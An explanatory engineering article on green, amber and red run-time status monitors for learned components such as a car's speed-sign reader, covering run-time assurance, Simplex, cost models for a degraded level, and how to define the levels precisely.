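# Three-level status indicators for learned systems in safety-critical operation

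## What a three-level status says about a learned system

A three-level status indicator shows whether a machine may currently rely on one of its learned components fully, only under restrictions, or not at all. The indicator usually uses traffic-light colours. A learned component is a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing as rules, such as a neural network that reads camera images. Cars, aircraft, robots, industrial plants and clinical devices now contain such components, some in places where a wrong output can injure somebody.

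*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) bases its worked example on a car with a learned component that reads speed-limit signs. In clear air, the component reads nearly every sign correctly and the car drives at its normal speed. In fog, the signs lose contrast and the component starts to mistake one number for another, so the car limits its speed to give the camera time to collect more images of each sign before the car has to act on it. If the fog thickens and the component makes more mistakes than the designers can accept, the car hands over to a human driver or stops.

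A separate function, the status monitor, has to trigger these changes by deciding during operation which level applies to the sign reader. Green means full use under routine supervision. Amber means use only under stated restrictions, here the speed cap. Red means that the car stops using the sign reader's output for control and fallback begins. Each level includes its action, because an amber lamp without the speed cap would leave the car as exposed as before. The level describes the sign reader, not the weather, so a different sign reader trained on plenty of foggy images might stay green in the same fog.

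### Why a learned component needs an indicator

A conventional part often fails in a way that other equipment can detect. A broken sensor wire gives a reading outside the possible range, and a program that meets an illegal value stops. But a sign reader that misreads a speed limit in fog still delivers the wrong value on time and in the right format. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, point to ISO 21448 as the standard for such hazards, which arise from performance limits or gaps in the specification rather than from a malfunction.

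*Lost in Fog* (2026) tests driving models that produce both a planned path and a written explanation. Under severe image noise, the planned path broke down while the explanations stayed fluent and coherent, so someone reading only the explanations would often have had no reason to worry. A check that looked for changes in wording between each noisy image and its clean original caught only 63.3% of the cases it should have flagged and raised false alarms on 27.1% of the sound ones.

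The obvious remedy is to use the component's own confidence. A typical classifier computes a raw score z for each sign it knows and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probabilities add up to one whatever the image shows, and they depend only on the differences between the scores. In a system that recognizes three signs, scores of 14, 11 and 10 give the leading sign a probability of about 94%. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 might look like weak evidence for every sign, but they give the same 94%. Fog can therefore lower every score without changing the confidence.

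A drop in confidence is often a useful hint, but it does not always accompany an error. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) lists excessive confidence in wrong predictions among the known weaknesses of deep neural networks. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, cites a 2019 result by Ovadia and colleagues that uncertainty estimates get worse when the data shift away from the training set, which is when a monitor most needs them.

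The car also cannot check the sign reader's answers as it drives. An engineer can count the mistakes in a laboratory, where somebody has labelled every image, but nobody supplies the right answers on the road, and a car that already had them would not need the reader. A digital map can confirm some speed limits, though probably not one on a temporary sign at roadworks. The check in *Lost in Fog* has the same problem because it needs a clean copy of each image, which a car in real fog does not have.

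A learned component also has no written rules to check its behaviour against. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, observes that data determine a learned component's behaviour, whereas instructions determine that of ordinary software. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification of a learned component is a set of training examples. A monitor for conventional software can raise an alarm when the software breaks a known rule. Bensalem and colleagues argue that a monitor for a learned component has to predict from samples whether the current input is safe, and they liken the result to a traffic light.

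The status is itself a prediction, so it can be wrong, and even a correct status can be useless. Bensalem and colleagues note that a monitor strict enough to warn about every input makes the neural network perfectly safe but ruins its performance.

### Run-time assurance and its vocabulary

The architecture around the monitor is older than the current interest in neural networks. In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor watches an untrusted function and replaces its output when needed. *GURU* traces the pattern to the Simplex architecture, which it credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. The standards body ASTM has since described it for unmanned aircraft in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). An input manager first checks the incoming data for consistency. A safety monitor then compares the behaviour of the untrusted function, or of the whole aircraft,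 with thresholds the designers set in advance. When the behaviour crosses a threshold, the monitor commands a switch to take its output from a recovery function. It may return control to the untrusted function once that function behaves acceptably again. A human can serve as the recovery function.

The simplest arrangement is a binary switch, with either the learned component or a backup in control. A three-level status adds a middle level, amber, at which the learned component stays in control under tighter limits. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a "shield" may restrict or modify a proposed action that breaks a safety constraint. The system switches fully to the safe controller only when such local corrections can no longer keep it safe or the assumptions behind the learned controller have failed.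 Unlike an amber speed cap, which stays in force for as long as there is doubt about the component, a shield acts on single commands.

A three-level status helps only if the monitor that produces it is more trustworthy than the system it monitors. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) requires a higher level of assurance for the monitor, the switch and the backup than for the untrusted function, and evidence that no machine-learning failure can make the monitor fail. This is a problem for status monitors that are themselves trained networks, such as the one built by Vardal and colleagues. Such a monitor can supply useful evidence, but under the aviation paper's requirements it could hardly be the final check, and a designer would want a simpler, assured one beneath it.

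Much of the monitor's evidence concerns two boundaries. The first is the edge of the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions engineers designed the system for, such as the roads, weather and time of day. The second is the edge of the training data, and an input unlike that data is called out-of-distribution. If the car's ODD includes light fog but nearly all the training images show clear days, a foggy image is inside the ODD but out of distribution. Dario and colleagues point out that the two boundaries are unrelated in theory, although developers generally collect training data to represent the ODD. They also stress that neither boundary marks where mistakes begin, since a model may cope with an unfamiliar image and fail on a familiar one. Crossing a boundary is therefore a reason to consider amber or red, but is not enough to decide the status.

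Even the ODD boundary can be hard for a system to detect. The National Academies give the example of a system meant only for freeways in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning can show that the car is on a freeway, but the system may need computer vision to check for fog, and if that check uses a learned component, it will make its own errors.

At amber, the system should switch to degraded mode, in which it keeps operating with reduced speed, scope or authority. This limits the damage from a mistake and can also make the mistake less likely. The National Academies describe a vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead and say it should slow down and move closer, because the vision system may recognise the object at shorter range.

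Fallback is what happens when the machine may no longer use the learned component: a backup controller or a human takes over, or the machine stops. Each of these takes time, so *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) requires a monitor to predict a safety violation early enough for the system or its user to act. A red light that comes on at the moment the component misreads the sign is accurate, but it leaves little time for fallback.

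For an automated vehicle, fallback may end in a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped condition to which the system or a user brings the vehicle when its trip cannot or should not continue. A vehicle in this condition can still be in danger, for example if it has stopped in a motorway lane in fog. Designers will also meet the newer term "mitigated risk condition", which was increasingly used during the drafting of the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles. A draft amendment of May 2026, listed by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in an annex table. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes the adoption of the rules in June 2026.

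### Alarm urgency, hardware health and autonomy level

Pilots could confuse a red or amber status indicator with existing cockpit alerts, which use the same colours with different meanings. Section 25.1322 of the US airworthiness standards for transport aeroplanes sorts these alerts by how soon the crew must respond. A warning, shown in red, requires immediate awareness and an immediate response. A caution, shown in amber or yellow, requires immediate awareness and a later response. An advisory requires awareness and may require a later response.

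A status grades what the machine may do with the component. Urgency depends on what is left for people to do, so a red status can be less urgent than an amber one. If the vision component of an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera goes red and an assured backup takes over at once, the crew may have nothing pressing to do, and an advisory might be enough. In a car, an amber restriction that requires the driver to watch the road again needs the driver's attention immediately, even though the component is still in use.

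The status is also separate from hardware health. In the thickest fog, a maintenance display could show that the sign reader's lens is clean, its processor passes its self-test and images arrive at the full rate, while the reader's status is red. Conversely, a car with several cameras may lose one and keep its reader at green, provided that tests have shown the reader can work adequately without it. A hardware fault is one piece of evidence among others that the monitor uses.

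SAE International's standard J3016 grades driving automation from 0 to 5 according to how a driving feature divides the work between the human and the system. The level describes the feature's design and doesn't change with its status during operation. A Level 4 feature drives itself within its operational design domain and handles its own fallback, and it remains Level 4 when its sign reader goes from green to amber to red during a foggy trip. A Level 2 feature needs a supervising driver at all times, even if its sign reader stays green all day.

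Green permits different things in those two cars, however. In the Level 2 car, "full use" includes a driver who watches the road and can overrule a misread sign, whereas in the Level 4 car nobody needs to watch. The same error rate could reasonably justify green in the Level 2 car and amber in the Level 4 car, and an assessor cannot judge either status until the designer has defined full use.

### Older traffic lights in industry

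Factories have long fitted machines with stack lights, columns of coloured lamps visible from across the floor. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, assigns red to hazardous conditions that need immediate action, yellow to abnormal conditions or approaching critical ones, and green to normal conditions. OPC Unified Architecture, a standard for exchanging industrial data, gives each value a status code whose two highest bits mark the value as good, uncertain or bad. A receiver should not use a bad value, and an uncertain one may be unsuitable for some purposes. The uncertain label is probably the closer precedent for amber, because it limits use without forbidding it and software can act on it without an operator looking. But it leaves the choice of response to the receiver, whereas a three-level status fixes the response in advance. It is also easier to decide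 which label applies under both conventions. Turning a lamp yellow for an overheated bearing takes a thermometer and a temperature limit, but no instrument on the car measures whether its sign reader has misread a sign in fog, so the status monitor has to infer it.

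## Deciding whether two levels are enough

Before defining amber, a designer should check that the machine needs it. A binary switch is simpler, and for some machines it is enough.

### The binary switch at its best

The best-known binary switch is the Simplex architecture, an early form of run-time assurance. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) proposed it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* for industrial computers that have to stay dependable while engineers upgrade them. The untrusted function is a high-performance controller, and a simple controller takes over when the machine gets close to an unsafe state. Crenshaw (2008) summarizes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

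For example, an untested program can sort a list of numbers quickly, and a short check then tests whether the result is in order and contains the same numbers. If the check fails, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list again. The final list will be right whatever mistakes the fast program contains, as long as there is time to sort twice. The backup can also be much less capable than the program it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* treats this difference as fundamental to Simplex, because designers deliberately give up capability in the backup to get behaviour they can analyse.

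*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026), from the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, applies the idea to neural networks. The system has two isolated software environments on one chip. One runs the neural network under Linux, and the researchers treat everything in it as untrustworthy. The other runs the backup and the monitor and controls the motors. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath both, keeps them apart, so a crash or break-in on the Linux side cannot reach the motors directly. Three of the seven authors declare shares in the company behind the hypervisor.

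Their first machine was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole has to balance upright at the end of it. The monitor reads the angles of the arm and the pole and the speed at which each is changing. These four numbers, measured from the balanced position, form a vector x, and the monitor turns them into a single instability index:

index = xᵀPx

The researchers chose the matrix P so that an index below 1 means the backup can still bring the pole upright. When the index reaches 1, the monitor switches to the backup. The network gets control back only after the index falls to 0.1, which prevents rapid switching.

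In the test shown in the paper, a strong push made the network start to lose the pole. The monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the pole, and the network then took over again. The paper gives no success rate over repeated pushes. The researchers also sampled states at the edge of the safe region in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the backup recovered from every state they sampled. Computing the index took less than half a microsecond, but the slowest round trip through the network used 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. A full guarantee would require the monitor to check the predicted next state too, since one bad command could carry the pole past the point of recovery between two checks. Nesti and colleagues omitted that step because computing time was short, and they report that the problem never arose.

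Two levels suit the pendulum because the monitor can measure how close the pole is to falling, so it doesn't have to assess whether the network is fit. Switching to the backup also does little harm, because the pole stays up either way. Neither reason holds for a sign reader in fog. The monitor has to infer its mistakes, and the fallback is to stop the car or hand control to a driver who was doing something else. Engineers have tried to reduce needless fallbacks within Simplex. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes one such variant, Neural Simplex, in which the backup passes limited information to the main controller.

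The second Sant'Anna machine, a small rover, has more than two levels. A network that receives distances from a laser scanner steers it along a corridor about 20 metres long with two turns. When nothing is close, the network's commands go straight to the wheels. As the rover approaches a wall or an obstacle, trusted software caps its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and finally stops it until a person acknowledges the stop. To imitate a cyber-attack, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands, which raised the rover's top speed from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover weaved towards the walls, but the caps slowed it and it reached the end without a stop. With only a binary switch, it would have either kept full speed near the walls or stopped in the corridor. The caps depend on distance, not on the network's fitness, so the rover has no status monitor in the strict sense,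 but slowing down is a useful middle action.

### When amber is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the learned component is currently unfit for full use. The table shows the loss for each level over a fixed period of operation, such as the next minute, in arbitrary units.

| Level | Cost if the component is fit | Cost if it is unfit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, full use | 0 | L | pL |
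| Amber, degraded use | d | d + l | d + pl |
| Red, fallback | f | f | f |

L is the expected harm from relying fully on an unfit component, and l is the harm that remains if the component is unfit but the restriction is in place. The restriction delays the car whether or not the component is fit, and d is the loss from that delay. Fallback causes a loss of f in either case.

Green is cheaper than amber when pL < d + pl, which rearranges to

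p < d / (L − l)

Amber is cheaper than red when d + pl < f, or

p < (f − d) / l

Amber has a range of its own only if the first threshold is lower than the second. Writing that as an inequality and simplifying it gives

d/f < 1 − l/L

The left-hand side is the disruption caused by the restriction as a share of the disruption caused by fallback. The right-hand side is the share of the harm that the restriction removes. A speed cap that removes 80% of the harm is therefore worth having if it causes less than 80% as much disruption as falling back.

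Suppose that L = 1000, l = 200, d = 5 and f = 50. Amber (degraded use) then has the lowest expected loss from p = 0.6% to p = 22.5%. A binary switch changes between green (full use) and red (fallback) where pL = f, which is at p = 5%. At that point green and red both have an expected loss of 50, while amber has 5 + 0.05 × 200 = 15. Amber's advantage is largest here, at 35, and shrinks on both sides. At 1% the expected loss is 7 for amber and 10 for green, and at 20% it is 45 for amber and 50 for red.

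If the speed cap is nearly as bad as stopping, with d = 45, amber is never the best choice. Amber has a lower expected loss than green only above 5.6%, but red already has a lower expected loss than amber above 2.5%. At 5%, amber's expected loss is 55, which is higher than that of green or red. With the other values unchanged, d has to be below 40 for amber to be the best choice over any range.

Even when amber passes this test, it may save very little. If the monitor is as sharp as the pendulum's, p is nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the machine rarely needs amber. If the car spends 2% of its time in fog, where p is near 5%, amber saves 35 units per minute in fog, or 0.7 per minute averaged over all driving. The designer can compare that saving with the cost of building and verifying the extra level.

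The model also puts delays and injuries on one scale, so enough saved time could justify some extra harm. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, reject that kind of trade. Their method for simplifying the hardware of automated vehicles considers a design's cost only after the design meets the safety requirements. A designer can add the same rule here by setting a ceiling on expected harm. If the ceiling is 20 units a minute, amber is acceptable only while 200p is at most 20, so amber has to end at 10% instead of 22.5%. Fallback should meet the ceiling too, but it may exceed it.

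### The risk of falling back

Fallback can itself be dangerous, so f should not be set close to zero by default. A car stopped in a motorway lane is still in danger, and an aircraft that loses its camera guidance and stops on an active runway is in the way of the next aircraft to land. If f were close to zero, amber would be pointless, because the car could stop at the slightest doubt.

In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) use a taxonomy by Stolte and colleagues that separates a minimal risk condition from a safe state. A vehicle in a safe state poses no unreasonable risk, whereas one in a minimal risk condition has arrived where its safety mechanism was meant to bring it, and the risk there may still exceed the accepted threshold. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses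 its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied the braking rate and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that the manoeuvre could be unsafe under their assumptions.

In some places, a car may have no proper fallback. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated car that reaches roadworks outside its ODD and calls a remote operator to guide it through. If the radio link then fails, neither the operator nor the car's system can carry out a proper fallback. They propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition using a system dedicated to that task. A similar rule would suit amber. A car at amber should probably not enter a long tunnel if it could not fall back safely inside it.

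The value of f therefore changes along the route. If f is only 5 units, as it might be in an empty car park, the restriction carries the same penalty as stopping, so amber disappears and the car should fall back once p passes 0.5%. If f is 100 units, amber extends to 47.5%. The boundary between green and amber stays at 0.6% for any f large enough for amber to exist, because f does not appear in the formula for that boundary.

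A developer who exaggerates the danger of stopping will get a wide amber range from the formula, which makes it easier to justify carrying on. An assessor should therefore demand as much evidence for f as for L. If f really is high, making the stop safer may do more good than refining the status. For example, the developer could give the car enough independent sensing to reach the hard shoulder.

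### Wald, Chow and Yao on a third option

Statisticians added a third option to two-way decisions long before anyone had to supervise a neural network. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. After each case, the investigator takes one action, takes the other or keeps sampling. The investigator sets the tolerable risk of each wrong decision in advance. Wald's longer paper of the same year, *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, covers the theory.

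Suppose the car compares its sign reader with a digital map, and a fit reader disagrees with the map at 2% of signs and an unfit one at 10%. The test keeps a running ratio of the probability of the results if the reader is unfit to their probability if it is fit, starting at 1. A disagreement multiplies the ratio by 0.10/0.02 = 5, and an agreement multiplies it by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. If the designer accepts a 1% risk of each mistake, the usual approximate limits are 99 and 1/99. The car treats the reader as unfit if the ratio rises above the upper limit, treats it as fit if the ratio falls below the lower limit, and otherwise keeps comparing. From the starting value, the ratio passes the upper limit after three disagreements in a row and the lower limit after 54 agreements in a row.

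An inspector who samples a batch of goods can leave it in the warehouse until the test is over, but the car has to keep driving past those 54 signs during its test. Amber lets it do so with less exposure than green and without the disruption of a stop. Wald's test is therefore a good argument for amber when more evidence is coming. If no more evidence is expected, waiting has no value, and amber is justified only if the restriction is worthwhile in itself.

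Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives a rule for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to answer. The system rejects an input when the probability of its best answer falls below a threshold set by the relative losses from an error and a rejection. If an error has a loss of 1000 and a rejection has a loss of 50, the system should reject whenever the chance of error is above 5%. This is the binary switch in the worked example, with rejection as the fallback. Designers who cite Chow in favour of amber need to add the premise that the component remains useful under restrictions, because the rule does not contain it.

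Chow's rule also relies on correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for separate classes of data. A status monitor's estimate of p will contain errors, and amber reduces the expected loss from some of them but increases it from others. If the monitor reports 4% when the truth is 12%, a binary switch leaves the component in full use with an expected loss of 120, compared with 29 under amber. If the monitor reports 20% when the truth is 60%, a binary switch falls back with a loss of 50, compared with an expected loss of 125 under amber. A monitor that underestimates p is therefore most dangerous when its estimate is near the top of the amber range.

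Yao's three-way decisions are the closest match to a status with three levels. Yao's web page *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* describes one region for acceptance, one for rejection and a boundary region for deferring or abstaining. Two thresholds, α and β, separate the regions, and both follow from the costs of the three decisions. If acceptance means green, deferment means amber and rejection means red, the six costs in the table above give these thresholds for the probability that the component is fit:

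α = 1 − d / (L − l)

β = 1 − (f − d) / l

They are the cost model's thresholds, expressed as the probability that the component is fit rather than unfit. In the worked example, the component is green when it is at least 99.4% likely to be fit and red when that probability is below 77.5%. Like the cost model, Yao's theory doesn't guarantee a middle region. *Probabilistic model criteria with decision-theoretic rough sets* uses the differences between losses to generate ten types of model, some with three decisions and the others with only two. The condition on d/f similarly divides machines into those that call for three levels and those for which two are enough.

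### Objections to a middle level

A third level means more to verify. Two levels allow two changes of status, from green to red and back, while three allow six. A car with five learned components has 32 possible combinations of status with two levels and 243 with three. Amber may also need extra hardware. Ferreira and Fallahi argue that what a vehicle must keep working after a fault depends on whether it has to continue driving in a degraded mode or only reach a minimal risk condition. After losing a camera, a car that carries on slowly needs enough sensing for the rest of the trip, rather than just the half-minute it would need to pull over.

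Part of the answer is to keep the restriction simple. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) prefers Simplex for real-time systems with limited computing power, partly because architectures that blend the commands of two controllers are hard to certify. A speed cap avoids blending and is easy to verify. In the Sant'Anna rover, trusted software passes on the lower of the requested speed and a limit. The designer still has to show that driving under the cap is safe, however simple the code is. A binary switch also needs such work, because its single threshold has to be both safe and tolerable in daily use. Nesti and colleagues, for example, kept the rover's side distances small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

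Some machines have no useful middle action. An airbag fires or stays folded, and a pendulum with half its motor power would probably fall sooner. In the cost model, l is then close to L, so the restriction prevents almost no harm and is worth having only if it has almost no drawbacks. The objection is correct for these machines, and they should keep the binary switch. Before deciding that a machine is one of them, though, the designer should consider restrictions other than reduced speed. A clinical system that flags suspicious scans cannot usefully slow down, but at amber it could require a second clinician to look at every scan before anyone acts on the result.

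Harm may also arrive too fast for amber to help. When the Sant'Anna researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, it had to stop immediately, and the monitor triggered the stop within the scanner's 100-millisecond cycle. A design that forced the rover to spend time at each speed cap first would have been worse than a binary switch. However, a three-level system doesn't have to pass through amber, and it should always be able to go straight from green to red. When a hazard develops slowly, an earlier amber also makes a later stop easier. With braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 108 km/h needs 75 metres to stop once the brakes are on, but only 33 metres at 72 km/h. If the fog has already brought the car to amber, the sudden failure happens at the lower speed.

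The hardest objection to answer is that people will get used to amber. A binary switch forces somebody to deal with a failing component because it stops the machine. At amber the machine still works, if slowly, and a fleet operator with deliveries to make may leave it there for weeks. Experiments are needed to find out how drivers and operators actually respond to two, three or four levels, but the cost model already gives a reason for concern. Amber at p = 5% costs 15 units every minute. If f is a one-off cost, as it might be for a single stop and a tow, amber has cost more than fallback before the end of the fourth minute. A designer who compares one minute of amber with a complete fallback will greatly underestimate the cost of amber.

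The comparison has to cover the whole time the machine is likely to stay at amber. On a foggy stretch that ends in two minutes, continuing slowly means a loss of 30 units, which is better than stopping. If a camera has drifted out of alignment and will not correct itself, the loss grows with every minute, and the car should leave the road at the next safe opportunity. Amber therefore needs a time limit that the operator cannot extend at will. A company that cannot accept such a limit because its business depends on running at amber would be better off with a binary switch.

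### When a fourth level pays

The same reasoning applies to any further level with its own action. Suppose that the car could also crawl to the next exit with its hazard lights on, at a price of 20 units and with a remaining harm of 50. The place to test this option is p = 22.5%, where amber and red both cost 50. Crawling costs 20 + 0.225 × 50, or about 31, so it is worth adding. Amber would then run from 0.6% to 10%, crawling from 10% to 60%, and red would begin above that. In general, if the new level has price d₂ and remaining harm l₂, with d₂ between d and f and l₂ below l, it has a range of its own when

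(f − d₂) / (f − d) > l₂ / l

A fourth level can pass this test and still be useless. If crawling had a fixed loss of 30 and a remaining harm of 80, its expected loss at the same point would be 48. That is at most 2 units better than the next best option, and crawling would be the best option only when p is between 20.8% and 25%. Few monitors could reliably place p in such a narrow range. The Sant'Anna rover has four levels (full speed, two speed caps and a stop), but in ordinary runs neither cap changed anything, because the network never commanded more than 1 metre per second. The caps took effect only when the researchers tampered with the commands. For a learned component, a fourth level makes sense if it has a clearly different action, that action is often needed, and the monitor can detect when it is.

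## Defining the three levels

If a machine needs an amber level, the designer has to define the levels precisely enough that different people would apply them the same way. One way to test a definition is to have two engineers each mark the status for every second of the same recorded drive. The definition is incomplete wherever their marks differ.

Some published definitions are probably too vague for engineers to apply consistently. The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a widely used collection of open-source robot software. Open Robotics' *Diagnostic System for Robots Running ROS* ties three levels to green, yellow and red. The middle level, "Warn", applies to unexpected behaviour that somebody should resolve and that may affect operation. One engineer might set the sign reader to "Warn" as soon as fog appears, because fog may affect operation, while another might leave it at "OK" because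 they expect a camera to see less in fog.

Numbers help, but they can be inconsistent with the accompanying text. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) translates a sample ODD from sentences into formulas. The sentence allows speeds up to 60 km/h, but the formula requires a speed below 60, so a car travelling at exactly 60 is inside the ODD only under the sentence's wording.

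### The parts of a definition

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines with learned control, lists what developers should specify for each condition they monitor: the assumption at stake, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who may resolve the event. A status level also needs a time window, an exit condition and a link to the safety case, the structured argument that the machine is safe enough to use. The following is a possible definition of amber for the sign reader, with invented numbers.

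| Part | Sample entry for amber |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Estimated share of images in which the reader gets the sign right |
| Window | Average over the last 10 seconds, updated every half second |
| Entry | At least 90% but below 98% |
| Exit | To green after a full minute at 99% or more; to red as soon as the average is below 90% |
| Response | Speed cap of 80 km/h, reached within 10 seconds |
| Authority | The car applies and lifts the cap; the driver cannot override it |
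| Evidence | Labelled test drives in fog at up to 80 km/h, with the current camera and software version |
| Claim | The car acts on a wrong limit at no more than 1 sign in 1,000 |

The claim should be the same at all three levels, and only the way the machine meets it should change. At green, the reader is accurate enough at any permitted speed. At amber, the speed cap must compensate for the reader's extra mistakes, and at red the safety case must rely on the fallback. If the designer cannot show that the cap is enough, the reader should go to red instead of amber. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also argues that a degraded mode needs its own explicit boundary, because it is not just normal operation with worse performance.

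The evidence entry lists the camera and the software version because either can change. A retrained reader may be better on average but worse in fog, so test drives of the old version don't justify the new version's amber status.

The time window is easy to get wrong. In *Why we did not extend /diagnostics?*, a forum thread among robot developers from September 2026, one developer describes a rover whose gyroscope reported every turn in the wrong direction for months while every status read OK. The developer wrote a check that compared the gyroscope with the wheel sensors during turns and required three continuous seconds of disagreement. It never fired, even on a recording in which the developer had deliberately reversed the gyroscope, because the longest unbroken turn on a real drive lasted only 0.9 seconds.

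Counting samples worked better. The new check raised a fault once it had 200 samples from turns and 80% of them disagreed. On the same recording, 6% of samples disagreed when the gyroscope was the right way round, compared with 80% when it was reversed. A threshold nearer the middle of that range would be safer, because the current one is right at the faulty value, although the developer calls the margin wide.

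### Four quantities to judge

The sample definition uses expected accuracy, but a designer could choose another quantity. The table defines the sign reader's levels in four ways, again with invented numbers.

| Quantity | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | At least 98% of images | 90% to 98% | Below 90% |
| Position relative to the ODD boundary | All ODD conditions hold and visibility is at least 200 m | All hold and visibility is 100 to 200 m | Any condition fails, including visibility of at least 100 m |
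| Distance from the training data | No farther than 95% of ordinary test images | Farther than 95% but not 99.9% of them | Farther than 99.9% of them |
| Probability of harm from misread signs | Below the ceiling at full speed | Below the ceiling only under the speed cap | Above the ceiling even under the cap |

Expected accuracy is easy to explain and to compare with laboratory results, but it counts all mistakes equally. A sign reader that misreads 2 signs in 100, taking 120 for 100, is less accurate than one that misreads 1 in 100, taking 30 for 80, but much less dangerous. The car also has to estimate the reader's accuracy as it drives.

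Defining the levels by position relative to the ODD boundary gives the most repeatable results. Shakeri writes the ODD as a list of true-or-false statements, such as "the road is a motorway" and "no pedestrians are present", and the car is inside the ODD when all of them are true. This test gives only two levels, so the designer has to add a second, narrower set of limits to define amber. Shakeri leaves restricted ODDs for degraded operation to future work. The list may also omit attributes that its writer forgot. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, the system permits every value of an omitted attribute, so a car whose ODD doesn't mention smoke may drive through it at green. Measurement error can also make the level uncertain. If the visibility sensor is accurate to within 20 metres, a reading less than 20 metres from the limit between green and amber could mean either.

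Distance from the training data can help detect the smoke that the ODD's writer forgot, if smoky images look different enough from the training images. *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work by Cofer and colleagues that used both kinds of evidence for an aircraft taxiing with a neural network. One set of monitors measured the aircraft's position relative to the runway and the network's deviation from its training data. But the network may still read an unfamiliar image correctly. With the limits in the table, 5% of ordinary test images are past the green limit. At ten images a second, that is one every two seconds on average, so the status would keep flickering unless its definition included a time window.

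The probability of harm is closest to the claim in the safety case. It is also the hardest to estimate, because it is the product of the chance of a misreading and the chance that the misreading leads to a crash, and crashes are too rare to count during a trip. It also changes with traffic, so the sign reader could go from amber to green because the road had emptied, even though it was reading signs no better than before.

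A designer would do best to use the probability of harm in the safety case, where there is time to debate it, and to derive limits from it for quantities that the car can measure. Using several of these quantities is sensible if each keeps its own limit.

### Two meanings of amber

An amber status may mean that the learned system is known to be working less well, or that the monitor cannot determine how well it is working. Designs often combine these two meanings. ROS's *HealthStatus*, a message intended for robots rather than people, has a single warning value for a component that may have inaccurate data or minor problems.

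Lan and colleagues built a monitor with only two outputs, "safe" and "cannot tell". In their simulation, a neural network controls the speed of a car that follows another car. Every tenth of a second, a program called an interval observer calculates a lower and an upper bound for each position, speed and acceleration. The bounds allow for measurement noise, outside disturbances and every command the network could give for its possible inputs. The researchers prove that the true value lies between the bounds as long as the noise and disturbances stay within assumed limits. If the whole interval is inside the safe range, the monitor has proved that value safe. Otherwise its safety is undefined, either because the value is unsafe or because the interval is too wide.

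The simulation's starting values show how a safe car can fail this test. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres behind the car in front. The paper's safe gap is 1.4 seconds of travel plus 10 metres, or 38 metres at this speed, so the car is far enough back. But the observer's initial estimates are accurate only to within 1 metre for each position and 1 metre per second for each speed. Within those bounds, the gap could be as small as 38 metres and the car's speed as high as 21 metres per second, which would require a gap of 39.4 metres. The monitor therefore cannot prove that the gap is safe.

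Better calculation can reduce this kind of doubt without any change to the car. Lan and colleagues computed the bounds on the network's output in two ways, and the method that accounts for dependencies between neurons gave much tighter bounds. The monitor detected a fault that the researchers had added to the car's controls when it used the tighter bounds, but missed it with the looser ones. The tighter method took 6 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100 available.

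The same bounds could also justify a red status, because a value must be unsafe if its entire interval lies outside the safe range. A designer could then use green for an interval wholly inside the range, red for one wholly outside, and amber only for one that straddles the limit, meaning the value could be either safe or unsafe.

Runtime verification, in which a monitor checks a running system against a formal rule, also has three verdicts. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) gives the usual definition. The verdict is true if every possible continuation of the events so far satisfies the rule, false if every continuation breaks it, and inconclusive otherwise. Later events cannot change a true or false verdict. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes how to turn the rule into a finite-state machine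 that reads the events one by one and outputs the current verdict.

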